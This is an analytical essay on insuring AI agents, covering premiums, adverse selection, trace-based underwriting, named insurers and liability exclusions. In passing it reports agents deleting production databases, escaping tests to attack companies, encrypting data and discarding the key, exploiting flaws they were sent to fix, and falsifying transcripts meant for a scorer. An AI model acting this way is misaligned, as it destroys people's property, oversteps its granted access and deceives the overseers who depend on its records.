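
An insurer that misjudges a bad agent has to pay for the damage when the agent fails, whereas a reviewer who gives the agent a perfect score on a public registry loses nothing. The insurer therefore has a reason to find out how the agent behaves. If it then charges careful operators less, they save money by being careful even when nothing goes wrong.

### What a policy covers

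An insurance policy has four main parts. The insured event is what has to happen before the insurer pays. The deductible is the part of a loss that the customer bears, the limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the premium is the price. If a loss costs S, the deductible is D and the limit is C, the insurer pays

min(max(S − D, 0), C).

Suppose the supplies agent's operator is honest, but the agent sometimes falls for a fake supplier and sends it $700 of the buyer's money. Under a policy with a $100 deductible and a $1,000 limit, the insurer pays $600 and the operator owes the buyer the other $100.

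The insured event is hard to define for agents. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are designed for losses caused by an intruder. This agent used valid credentials, so a cyber insurer might not have to pay. A policy that Cowbell plans to sell to small US businesses from January 2027 avoids this problem by insuring against an "AI Incident". According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the term includes an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval, and the cover can extend to misdirected transactions. The $700 payment would probably qualify.

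Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An operator that switches its agent to a newer model could lose its cover without noticing.

Most insurance for agents is even less explicit. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The industry calls this silent cover. Insurers charge no separate premium for the agent, so an operator who makes it safer may save nothing.

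### From a risk to a premium

Suppose the chance of losing $700 is 0.5% per job and the policy has no deductible. The expected loss is 0.005 × $700 = $3.50. The insurer also has to cover its running costs and the capital it holds for bad years. If it adds 40% for these, the premium is $4.90, or about 8% of the operator's $60 fee.

| Chance of losing $700 | Expected loss | Premium | Saved by halving the risk |
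|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3.50 | $4.90 | $2.45 |
| 2% | $14.00 | $19.60 | $9.80 |
| 10% | $70.00 | $98.00 | $49.00 |

An operator who halves a 0.5% risk saves $2.45 per job in premiums, so that saving alone does not justify a safeguard that costs more. A $10 check on every job would not be worth buying even if it prevented every loss. A one-off improvement can pay for itself over enough jobs because its cost is fixed. If an operator spends $5,000 on better software that halves the risk, the lower premiums repay the cost after about 2,000 jobs.

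All of this assumes that the insurer knows the risk and lowers the premium when the risk falls.

### Operators who know more than the insurer

Suppose half of all operators have a 0.5% risk and the other half a 2% risk, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. Their average expected loss is $8.75, so the insurer charges everyone $12.25. This is a bad deal for a careful operator, whose expected loss is only $3.50. If the careful operators stop buying, the average loss among the rest is $14 and the premium has to rise to $19.60. This problem, in which the riskiest operators buy the most cover because the insurer cannot distinguish them from the others, is called adverse selection.

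In a classic 1976 analysis, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a single policy for everyone cannot last in a competitive market, because a rival can attract the careful customers with a cheaper policy that covers less. Customers may then sort themselves by the policy they choose. Leaving the 40% loading aside, suppose an insurer offers full cover for $14 and cover with a $500 deductible for $1, which is the fair price for a careful operator. The careful operator chooses the deductible policy, which costs it $3.50 on average, including the deductibles it expects to pay. A careless operator would pay an average of $11 with the deductible policy and $14 with full cover, so it chooses full cover only if avoiding a possible $500 loss is worth the extra $3 to it.

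A nervous individual might pay that $3, but a firm whose agents do thousands of small jobs has little reason to. If the firm cares only about its average cost, it will pretend to be careful at any deductible below $700. Insurers of large operators therefore have to measure risk themselves, because they cannot rely on customers to reveal it.

Insurers usually measure risk by past claims, but rare losses produce few claims. An agent with a 0.5% risk of loss per job has a 37% chance of completing 200 jobs without a loss, and an agent with twice that risk still has a 13% chance. It takes about 600 jobs without a loss to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.5%. At one job a week, that would take more than eleven years.

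*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. New uses and weaknesses appear about as fast, so an insurer that sets premiums from last year's claims may misprice the current agent.

Losses may also be becoming less frequent but larger. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, although they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest claims grew over a similar period. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that Google now faces a claim for at least $110 million from a solar company that says Google's AI search summaries defamed it.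 An insurer that relied on old data could charge too much to cover small errors and too little to cover large ones.

An insurer cannot determine a customer's risk just from the type of agent it runs. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and ability. Their success varied greatly between developers, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

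### Estimating risk from an agent's log

An agent does leave one kind of evidence that few human workers do, a detailed log of its messages and of every tool it uses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, call this log a trace and use it to estimate losses before any claims exist. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, prices the combination of a customer, a task and a trace, because a command that is harmless on a test system could be ruinous at a bank. It works as follows:

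1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. It scores how irreversible the action is (α). It also scores how much the action affects, how uncertain its result is, when in the job it happens, and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss. The action's risk is α times a weighted sum of the other four scores.
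3. The risk of the whole trace, R, gives 60% weight to the average action and 40% to the most dangerous ones.
4. A standard S-shaped curve converts R into a probability of failure, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aR + b)). The insurer has to set a and b separately for each kind of work.
5. The expected loss E is p times what the insurer would owe after the deductible and the limit, with a reduction if the agent's responsibility would be hard to prove.
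6. The premium is (1 + θ) × E + λ × T, where T is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, θ is the loading for costs, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for extreme losses.

An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, has an α of 0 and adds no risk, because α multiplies everything else. Sending an email has an α of 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. Almost all of the supplies agent's risk would come from paying the supplier, and none from comparing prices.

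Xu and colleagues work through one case in detail. A coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then updates a customer's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions only read or test something. The database update raises the estimated chance of failure from 5.9% to 22.6%, and after a final check it is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The paper puts T at about $18,327, sets θ to 5% and λ to 0.3, and adds $50 for administration:

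1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

The figure for T, the average cost of the worst 5% of cases, looks too low. If the job fails 22% of the time and a failure costs $29,200 on average, the worst 5% of cases are all failures and must average at least $29,200. Using that amount for T gives a premium of nearly $15,600.

Few customers would pay either premium for one database update. Stopping the agent before the update and having someone check it would be much cheaper. Xu and colleagues assume this would cost a typical software company $80, and they recommend intervening whenever the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of the check.

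Selective checks could also make the $10 safeguard worthwhile in the supplies job. Suppose the insurer can use traces to identify 5% of jobs with an 8% risk, while the other 95% have a risk of about 0.1%. The overall risk is still 0.5%. Checking only the high-risk jobs would cost 50 cents per job, averaged over all jobs. If the checks always worked, the average premium would fall from $4.90 to $0.98.

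### How well the method predicts losses

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on 25,000 simulated jobs for four types of customer. A single price for every user of the same AI product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a job, compared with $569 for the price based on traces. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. When customers could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the premium rose towards the cost of insuring the financial firms.

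The $569 is weak evidence of how accurately an insurer could price real agents. The simulation gave each job a hidden probability of failure and then generated the trace from that probability with a little noise, so a method that reads the trace would recover the probability fairly well. The pricing test also used the trace of the job being priced, whereas an insurer quoting in advance has only traces of earlier jobs.

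Results on real traces were weaker. The researchers scored 5,000 traces of coding agents from the SWE-smith collection and compared the scores with whether the agents had succeeded. The score ranked a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same traces did so 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer the simpler score because customers and claims adjusters can see how it was calculated, which is reasonable given the small difference. But ranking 64% of pairs correctly is a modest basis for charging one operator several times as much as another.

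The researchers also tested interventions on 1,000 real traces. Checking the riskiest 18.8% of jobs lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI models achieved about the same reduction but sent 51.3% of jobs for review. None of these jobs had a known cost, so the researchers used their own rules to assign the losses and the share of each loss that a check would prevent. The 72% depends on both assumptions.

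Experts reviewed 300 of the paper's risk labels and left 295 unchanged. But they fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of the cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that their figures are not final insurance rates and that nobody yet has settled claims to check them against.

The paper also limits the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and fixed permissions. An agent that buys supplies with a $1,000 limit leaves comparable records, unlike one that may do anything. The paper proves that the number of past jobs an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features it reads from the traces.

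Pricing from traces could also give operators a reason to edit them to look better. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack similarly falsified transcripts that they expected a scorer to read. An insurer would be safer relying on logs from the systems that carry out an agent's actions than on the agent's own account.

### A blueprint for underwriting agents

Trout and colleagues, whose blueprint came out in July 2026, also propose measuring agents directly instead of waiting for claims. Auditors would check an operator's safeguards against a written standard. Testers would try to trick the agent into doing harm and break parts of its surroundings to see how it copes. The insurer would use the test results in place of missing claims data, then adjust the premium for the agent's design, its safeguards and the industry it works in.

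The insurer would keep testing while the policy was in force. Later it might get data on each customer's AI use from cloud companies and model developers, much as some car insurers record how far and fast a customer drives. The amount of use matters as much as the risk per job. If an operator pays $4,900 to insure an expected 1,000 jobs but its agents do 10,000, the expected losses are $35,000.

Whether tests can predict losses is in dispute. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, which quotes the report, adds that most insurers instead look at how a company governs its AI, such as who approves and supervises a new system. These questions are easier to answer, but two operators with the same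 approval process could run agents with very different error rates. Tests seem worth doing as long as insurers later compare the scores with claims.

That comparison needs far more incidents than one insurer is likely to see, so the blueprint proposes a shared database of accidents and near misses. Its model is a project in which American insurers and anaesthetists pooled malpractice claims and used them to work out safer practices. Doctors who adopted the practices got discounts of 15–25%, and the death rate from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the project was probably not the only cause. It may be hard to repeat, because an insurer can profit by keeping its data from rivals, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. A 25% discount on a $4.90 premium would save only $1.23 a job.

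The blueprint also asks insurers to control extreme losses. These can make cover expensive even when the average loss is small. Suppose one agent has a 0.5% chance per job of losing $700, and another has a one-in-a-million chance per job of causing $3.5 million of damage. Both have an expected loss of $3.50 per job. If an insurer charges $4.90 per job and covers 10,000 jobs for each agent, it collects $49,000 per agent and expects about $35,000 in claims. The premiums will almost always cover the first agent's claims. The insurer will probably pay nothing for the second agent, but there is a 1% chance of a claim about 71 times as large as that agent's total premiums. The insurer therefore needs much more capital for the second agent and has to charge for it, unless it sets a low coverage limit or the operator removes the agent's ability to do that much damage.

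In simulations by Xu and colleagues, even premiums based on traces usually failed to cover claims and costs unless they included a charge for extreme losses. The largest charge they tested raised the share of cases in which premiums were sufficient from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Trout and colleagues propose that industry pools and governments take on part of the risk of the largest disasters and of failures that hit many customers at once.

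Many of the blueprint's 37 authors work for organisations that stand to gain from its advice. The lead author and three others work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents. Others work for insurers such as QBE and Generali, for the broker Aon, and for OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the lead author vouches for every claim. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

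This is a reason to discount some of the blueprint's claims more than others. AIUC estimates that good insurance could add some $200 billion to the US economy over ten years, but it got that figure by changing one score in an IMF forecast by amounts it chose itself, so the estimate is little more than an assumption. The argument that claims data quickly become outdated doesn't depend on AIUC's figures, and someone with no insurance to sell could reach the same conclusion.

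### What insurers sell

Armilla, a Canadian company that writes policies on behalf of larger insurers, comes closest to putting the blueprint's testing into practice. In 2025 it launched a liability policy with the insurer Chaucer that covers false outputs, models that get worse over time and the cost of defending claims, according to Insurance Journal (2025). *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025) quotes Armilla's chief executive as saying that the company can estimate a model's probability of failure directly, without years of claims data.

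Newsmax reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before covering them and turns down medical diagnosis and mental health applications. Each policy comes with an independent certification of the AI system, and Armilla (2026) says it has drawn on more than 500 evaluations. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists current coverage limits of $25 million in total per customer and $5 million per model.

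In one of Armilla's illustrations, which closely resembles the running example, a purchasing agent's accuracy falls below a level named in the policy, the agent orders from the wrong suppliers, and the insurer pays the clients' claims. If the policy required 99% accuracy, an agent that made one mistake in 200 jobs would stay above that level. Depending on the policy's wording, a buyer's $700 loss from such a mistake might then not count as an insured event. The deductible on a company-wide policy could also easily exceed $700.

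Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers policies for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to a spokesman cited in a Hindustan Times article. The policies cover both companies that build models and companies that use them. That limit would be ample for a buyer of office supplies but is small compared with the possible liabilities of the largest AI developers.

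AIUC combines a standard called AIUC-1, audits and insurance. Fortune (2025) describes independent auditors who try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and premiums that reflect how safe the agent proves to be. Because AIUC also provides the insurance, it has a reason to write a good standard, since a weak one would let bad risks into its own policies, but also a reason to promote the standard more widely than the standard's record justifies. ElevenLabs has begun to supply its voice agents with insurance attached, according to *Bot chargebacks, voyages, and AI liability* (Catalini, 2026).

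Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, promises the closest link between an agent's conduct and its premium. Its co-founder Jesús Santos explained the method in Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026). The customer gives Harbor details of the agent's model, tools, data and permissions, along with logs of its decisions. Harbor selects the relevant risks from a list of 45, estimates how often each failure happens and what it would cost, and compares the results with tests of other systems. It measures the agent again after each change to the model, tools or data, and Santos says the price is based on the new measurement.

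Harbor can also stop an action before it happens. In Santos's hypothetical example, a bank requires human approval for refunds above $5,000, and its agent tries to refund $7,200. Harbor's software blocks the payment and sends the case to a person. Because Harbor sets both the price and the controls, it could in principle charge less for an agent it rarely has to stop. But it has not disclosed its insurers, prices, limits or deductibles. It is negotiating with three large banks in Latin America, but Santos did not confirm how many paying customers it has there.

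Other insurers price agents much more simply. The chief executive of Testudo, which is affiliated with the Lloyd's of London insurance market, told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from facts such as which company supplies the customer's model and what the customer uses it for. This keeps costs down, which matters when the premium is small. But two operators with the same model and line of business may pay similar premiums even if one has far better safeguards, which invites the adverse selection that Rothschild and Stiglitz described.

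No insurer seems to have published a premium that varies with an agent's measured behaviour. Harbor, AIUC and Armilla all say that their assessments affect the price, but without a price list an operator cannot calculate how much it would save by halving its agent's error rate. There also seems to be no public record of a paid claim under any of these policies. Most of the policies are less than two years old, and insurers rarely publicise individual claims, so some may have paid out without any announcement. Until insurers release claims figures, outsiders cannot check whether the agents that insurers rate as safe cause fewer losses.

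## Whether insurance makes operators more careful

Insurance could make operators either more or less careful. An operator that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer now has more reason to prevent them, because it pays for them, and it can encourage the operator to take care through deductibles, inspections, conditions of cover and premiums that fall when the risk falls.

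### When an insurer can improve on no insurance

Take again the $10 safeguard that lowers the chance of an accidental $1,000 loss by two percentage points. An uninsured operator that can afford such losses saves $20 a job on average, so it buys the safeguard. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would save nothing and would leave the safeguard out. If the policy has a deductible D, and the insurer takes R off the premium for using the safeguard, the operator buys it when

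0.02 × D + R > $10.

Without a discount, the deductible would have to exceed $500, which is half the loss the operator wanted to insure. With a $100 deductible, a discount of just over $8 is enough. The insurer can afford the discount because the safeguard lowers its expected claims by 0.02 × $900, or $18.

The insurer also has to know that the operator uses the safeguard. Since the safeguard saves $20 and costs $10 per job, checking it is worth at most $10 per job. An operator with 10,000 jobs a year could justify an annual audit of up to $100,000, but one with 50 jobs could justify only $500.

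The insurer could instead refuse to pay a claim if the safeguard was missing, but this would hardly deter an operator with only $200 to lose. If the safeguard cuts the risk from 2% to zero, leaving it out saves that operator $10 a job and costs it an average of $4. The refusal mainly hurts the buyer, who loses the compensation. With such operators, the insurer has to check that the safeguard is in place before anything goes wrong.

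Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard, and starts from how careful people would be without insurance. Insurance can make them more careful only where something else has made them too careless. An operator that can pay for its losses already buys the $10 safeguard, so an insurer cannot improve on that. An operator with only $200 doesn't buy it, but a policy with a discount for buying it could persuade the operator to do so.

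A lack of assets is one such cause, and Trout lists several more. A company racing for customers may neglect safety research that its rivals could copy. A company close to bankruptcy may worry more about next month's sales than about an unlikely accident. Managers may expect the government to rescue them, or may be overconfident about disasters they have never experienced. He finds many of these problems among the companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

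Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that hurt third parties, because they cannot punish a careless company by no longer buying from it, as customers can. By this reasoning, insurance could help more with agents that break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, than with an agent that sometimes pays the wrong supplier. But customers cannot punish carelessness they don't notice, and they often cannot tell how safe an agent is, so insurance may help them more than this comparison suggests.

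Two studies of drivers that Trout cites fit this account. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence in 2004 that car insurance creates moral hazard. Jin and Vasserman later studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and they became 30% safer still. They had volunteered, so drivers who refuse monitoring might improve less. Still, the insurer in the second study could see how people drove and reward safe driving, as the discount R requires.

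### What makes an insurer put in the effort

How hard an insurer works to prevent losses depends, in Trout's account, on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and the competition.

An insurer can afford safety audits and visits from engineers for one large policy, but usually uses a standard form for a thousand small policies that add up to the same amount. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Only automated checks would be cheap enough for an operator whose agent handles $1,000 at a time.

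An insurer can learn about small, frequent losses by offering limited cover and examining the claims. A single claim for a catastrophe could ruin it, so it has to study the causes of catastrophes in advance or refuse to cover them. Studies of pollution insurance are broadly consistent with this. Cover for frequent minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents.

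For some risks, insurers can do little to make companies more careful. Asbestos took decades to make people ill, and by then a careless company might no longer exist to pay a higher premium. Rapid changes in technology or the law also make it hard for an insurer to know which precautions will reduce losses. Both are changing rapidly for AI agents, although most agent errors come to light much sooner than asbestos disease.

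Specialised insurers tend to be better at making operators careful. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those with worse results. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have a further advantage because the members keep the savings from fewer accidents and can put pressure on one another.

Competition between insurers can discourage them from investing in prevention. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium because it didn't pay for the improvement. A monopoly insurer keeps more of the benefit, but it may have a reason to hold standards down. Courts applying the negligence rule often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so a new safety method that becomes normal would expose the insurer's other customers to more claims if they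 hadn't adopted it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company's liability doesn't depend on whether its precautions were normal.

Insurers may not yet be looking closely at agents. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many underwriters are too optimistic.

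### Four kinds of disaster

To find out whether insurers can handle rare and unfamiliar risks, Trout examined their record in four fields.

| Risk | How insurers fared | Evidence that premiums reflected each customer's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Claims were only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite about $3 billion of insured losses from the NotPetya attack, but rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 | Little |
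| Pandemics | Life insurers had planned for one and coped with COVID-19, while insurers of interrupted businesses lost heavily | None given |
| Nuclear accidents | Cover has been profitable since the 1950s, with limits on what insurers pay | Surcharges broadly match the regulator's reports on each plant |
| Terrorism | Insurers charged nothing extra for it before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion | Some differences between industries since then |

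Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even with little data. His best example is nuclear power, where a 1981 analysis of premiums implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. When insurers have not thought of a danger, the losses can be ruinous. After the 2001 attacks, the price of cover per dollar insured at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

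An insurer can profit from careless customers by charging all of them enough or by excluding the worst losses, without making anyone safer. Of the four fields, only nuclear power provides good evidence that insurers can tell safer customers from more dangerous ones. There are few nuclear plants, the stakes at each are enormous, and insurers can send engineers to inspect them. An insurer of purchasing agents has none of these advantages, although it can read every agent's log.

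### Industries in which insurers helped reduce harm

Trout and colleagues give three examples of successful prevention, the first of which is car safety. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. The risk of serious injury when a car rolls over was 27% lower in models from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the ratings.

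A stronger car roof protects careful and careless drivers alike, so the insurers hardly had to change how their customers behaved. Insurers of agents could similarly test the models and tools that thousands of operators use. This testing would cost far less than inspecting each operator, and moral hazard among operators would matter less.

In anaesthesia, insurers pooled malpractice claims to find safer methods and gave discounts to doctors who used them. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. Premiums also fell, even though the average payment per successful claim rose.

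The third example followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Plant operators realised how much of their own loss from such an accident would have been uninsured. They set up an institute to accredit staff, organise inspections by engineers from other plants and share reports of incidents. A mutual insurer backed the institute and gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents then fell sharply.

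None of these histories isolates the effect of insurance, because medicine, car design and reactor technology were improving and regulators were tightening their rules at the same time. The role of insurers is clearest where they paid for something that no single company would have provided, such as crash tests or a collection of everyone's claims. Insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and building codes later incorporated its certificates. This was possible because a wiring standard stayed useful for years, while a standard for agents could be out of date within months.

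### The sceptics and cyber insurance

Cyber insurance resembles insurance for AI agents more closely than car or nuclear insurance does, but it has a worse record of making policyholders careful. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers did not share data on attacks, struggled to agree on basic security requirements and worded policies in ways that made them hard to compare. When competition for customers is strong, insurers that insist on better security lose business to those that don't. Insurers now commonly ask for multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. Trout and colleagues argue that insisting on it earlier could have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

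This complicates Trout's earlier defence of cyber insurers. In 2025 he blamed the same losses on the pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly protected systems, and counted them as a failure to foresee pandemics. Both explanations can be true, but cyber insurers already knew that weak security was a danger and had the means to reduce it.

Trout reports a more serious accusation by legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. After a breach, cyber insurers often provide lawyers, who keep damaging findings confidential so that nobody can use them in court. This makes the company harder to sue, but it and others learn less about preventing the next breach. An insurer of agents could cause the same problem by advising operators to keep fewer logs. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. Strict liability would help because victims would no longer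 have to prove carelessness, though they would still need evidence that the agent caused the harm. An insurer could also refuse to cover agents without complete logs, which it needs anyway to assess claims.

Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are riskier than others. Trout largely accepts this but replies that an insurer can demand specific protections without pricing them exactly. It can also charge by size and industry. An operator whose purchasing agent does twice as many jobs would then pay about twice as much. This makes the operator consider whether each job is worth the risk, but gives it no reason to do any single job more safely.

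Another worry is that insurers would lobby for weaker liability laws, because they pay when their customers lose in court. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and that a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. He adds that courts tend to award more when the defendant is insured. Higher awards might offset some of the effect of lobbying, but they also give insurers a stronger reason to lobby.

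Private inspection could also leave governments without expertise. Trout replies with the example of airbags, which insurers urged the US government to require in new cars. Insurers can test a requirement before it becomes law, but the government must know enough to judge the results. The objection therefore has some force where officials depend on insurers or AI companies for information.

### A narrow mandate or a broad one

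Judgment-proof operators have little reason to buy insurance, so a government may have to require it. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's research on drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety. But Trout argues that the wrong requirement would achieve almost nothing, and he compares two ways to design one for AI.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
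| Harms | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Accepted insurers | Any, including a company's own | Financially strong insurers that do not belong to the developer |

Under the broad design, several insurers would probably compete for a new market. They would sell small policies cheaply, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive has no independent reason to challenge its parent's optimism about risk, so the law would do little to make operators more careful.

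The narrow design would put so much of an insurer's money at risk that the insurer would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it, rather than wait for claims. With only a few customers, it could examine each one closely. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, but would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

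Trout would encourage the AI companies to form a mutual, and threaten them with a more expensive pool that the government would compel ordinary insurers to join. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the relevant knowledge. Because its members would also be the companies whose overconfidence it was supposed to correct, Trout would require it to hold a high credit rating, which it could lose if it set premiums too low. But a rating agency may not understand the technology any better than the insurers who refused to cover it.

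Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the outcome, although other organisations funded the research. The argument for the narrow design follows from his account of what motivates insurers. That design would not help the buyer of supplies, because it leaves out ordinary operators and small losses. A marketplace could require ordinary operators to have cover before they join and check their safeguards automatically, which might keep the cost of checking below the $10 a job that the safeguard can support.

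### Dishonest operators and agents that nobody told to misbehave

Liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured causes on purpose, so it would not pay if an operator deliberately diverted $700 of the buyer's money. The premium does not deter the theft either, because the operator has already paid it. Insurance can make operators more careful, but deterring dishonesty requires a bond, a reputation worth keeping or the threat of a lawsuit.

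Insurance could even help an operator who can make theft look like a mistake. The operator could have its agent pay $700 of the buyer's money to a fake supplier that the operator secretly controls, then report that someone had tricked the agent. After paying a $100 deductible, the operator would keep $600, and the buyer, fully repaid, would have no reason to investigate. The insurer would have to find out who received the payment before accepting the claim.

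The exclusion is harder to apply when an agent breaks a rule that nobody told it to break. Stewarts, a British law firm, notes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026) that courts have long had rules for deciding which employees' intentions count as the company's. It is still unknown whether insurers will try to apply similar rules to an agent's behaviour. The firm advises policyholders to start from the position that only a human mind can have intent, so an agent's actions cannot be intentional wrongdoing by the company. The dispute would then be about the instructions and supervision that people gave the agent.

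In the earlier example, an agent uses another company's discount code. If the operator had told it to use any code it could find, the insurer would have a strong case for refusing to pay. If the operator had tested the agent and never seen it do this, the exclusion should not apply. The case is less clear if the operator had seen the agent do this before and left it running because customers liked the prices. The insurer could argue that the operator had accepted the violations, but the outcome would depend on the policy's wording and what the operator knew.

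The answer affects how careful operators are. If courts treated an agent's choices as the operator's own, operators would lose their cover for these accidents. Operators with assets would then supervise their agents more closely, but victims of operators without assets would get nothing. If courts accept Stewarts' position, victims keep the cover, and the insurer has to encourage supervision through its premiums and conditions. An operator might prefer not to know what its agent does, because it could lose its cover if it knew. Insurers can counter this by requiring operators to review their agents' logs.

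### What policies covered in late 2026

American insurers began to limit their exposure to AI in general liability policies, which cover businesses for injury and damage to other people. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional wording that has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI since January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted the standard wording or something broader, but they give no source.

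The standard wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content such as text, images or code. A purchasing agent built on a language model fits that description, even if the harm comes from a payment it made rather than something it wrote. Trout and colleagues think it would be better to distinguish agents from systems that only produce content, because their risks differ.

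Cyber insurers have moved more cautiously. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG began reviewing and adapting their policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped tests and attacked companies. Most were clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE said it would continue to cover losses when AI leads to an ordinary cyber incident, and Beazley was developing new cover. Some executives were also discussing exclusions for particular cases, such as when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

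A company attacked by an agent is fairly well covered if it has a typical cyber policy. Stewarts explains that these policies cover unauthorised access and malicious code whoever or whatever is responsible, and that exclusions that would have left a victim like Hugging Face without cover are not yet common. The type of cover still matters. Artzt and deVadoss describe an attack reported in July 2026 in which an agent encrypted a company's database, discarded the key and destroyed the data. Ransom insurance would have been useless because there was no key to buy, so the company needed cover for lost data and interrupted business.

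It is less clear whether insurance covers damage done by a company's own agent, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases. Claims Journal describes a similar gap in cover when a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws and the agent exploits one of them and exposes confidential data.

When an agent harms others, the operator's cyber policy may not help unless it covers "system failure" and the facts fit the policy's definition. According to Stewarts, professional liability insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. An operator who can show good precautions could therefore defeat the victim's claim altogether, which is a further reason to take them. The victim could then go uncompensated, unless they have their own insurance.

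General liability insurance might cover a stranger's claim if the insurer has not excluded AI. Stewarts warns businesses about exclusions that apply whenever AI played any part in a loss. Under the broadest wording, an insurer might refuse to pay for a warehouse accident because software had written the work schedule. Such an exclusion leaves the operator uninsured for these losses, so insurance can't make it less careful about them. An operator with enough money to pay for the losses then has a strong reason to prevent them, but one with only $200 still has little reason to spend $10 on a safeguard, and no insurer requires it to.

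## What happens when many losses arrive together

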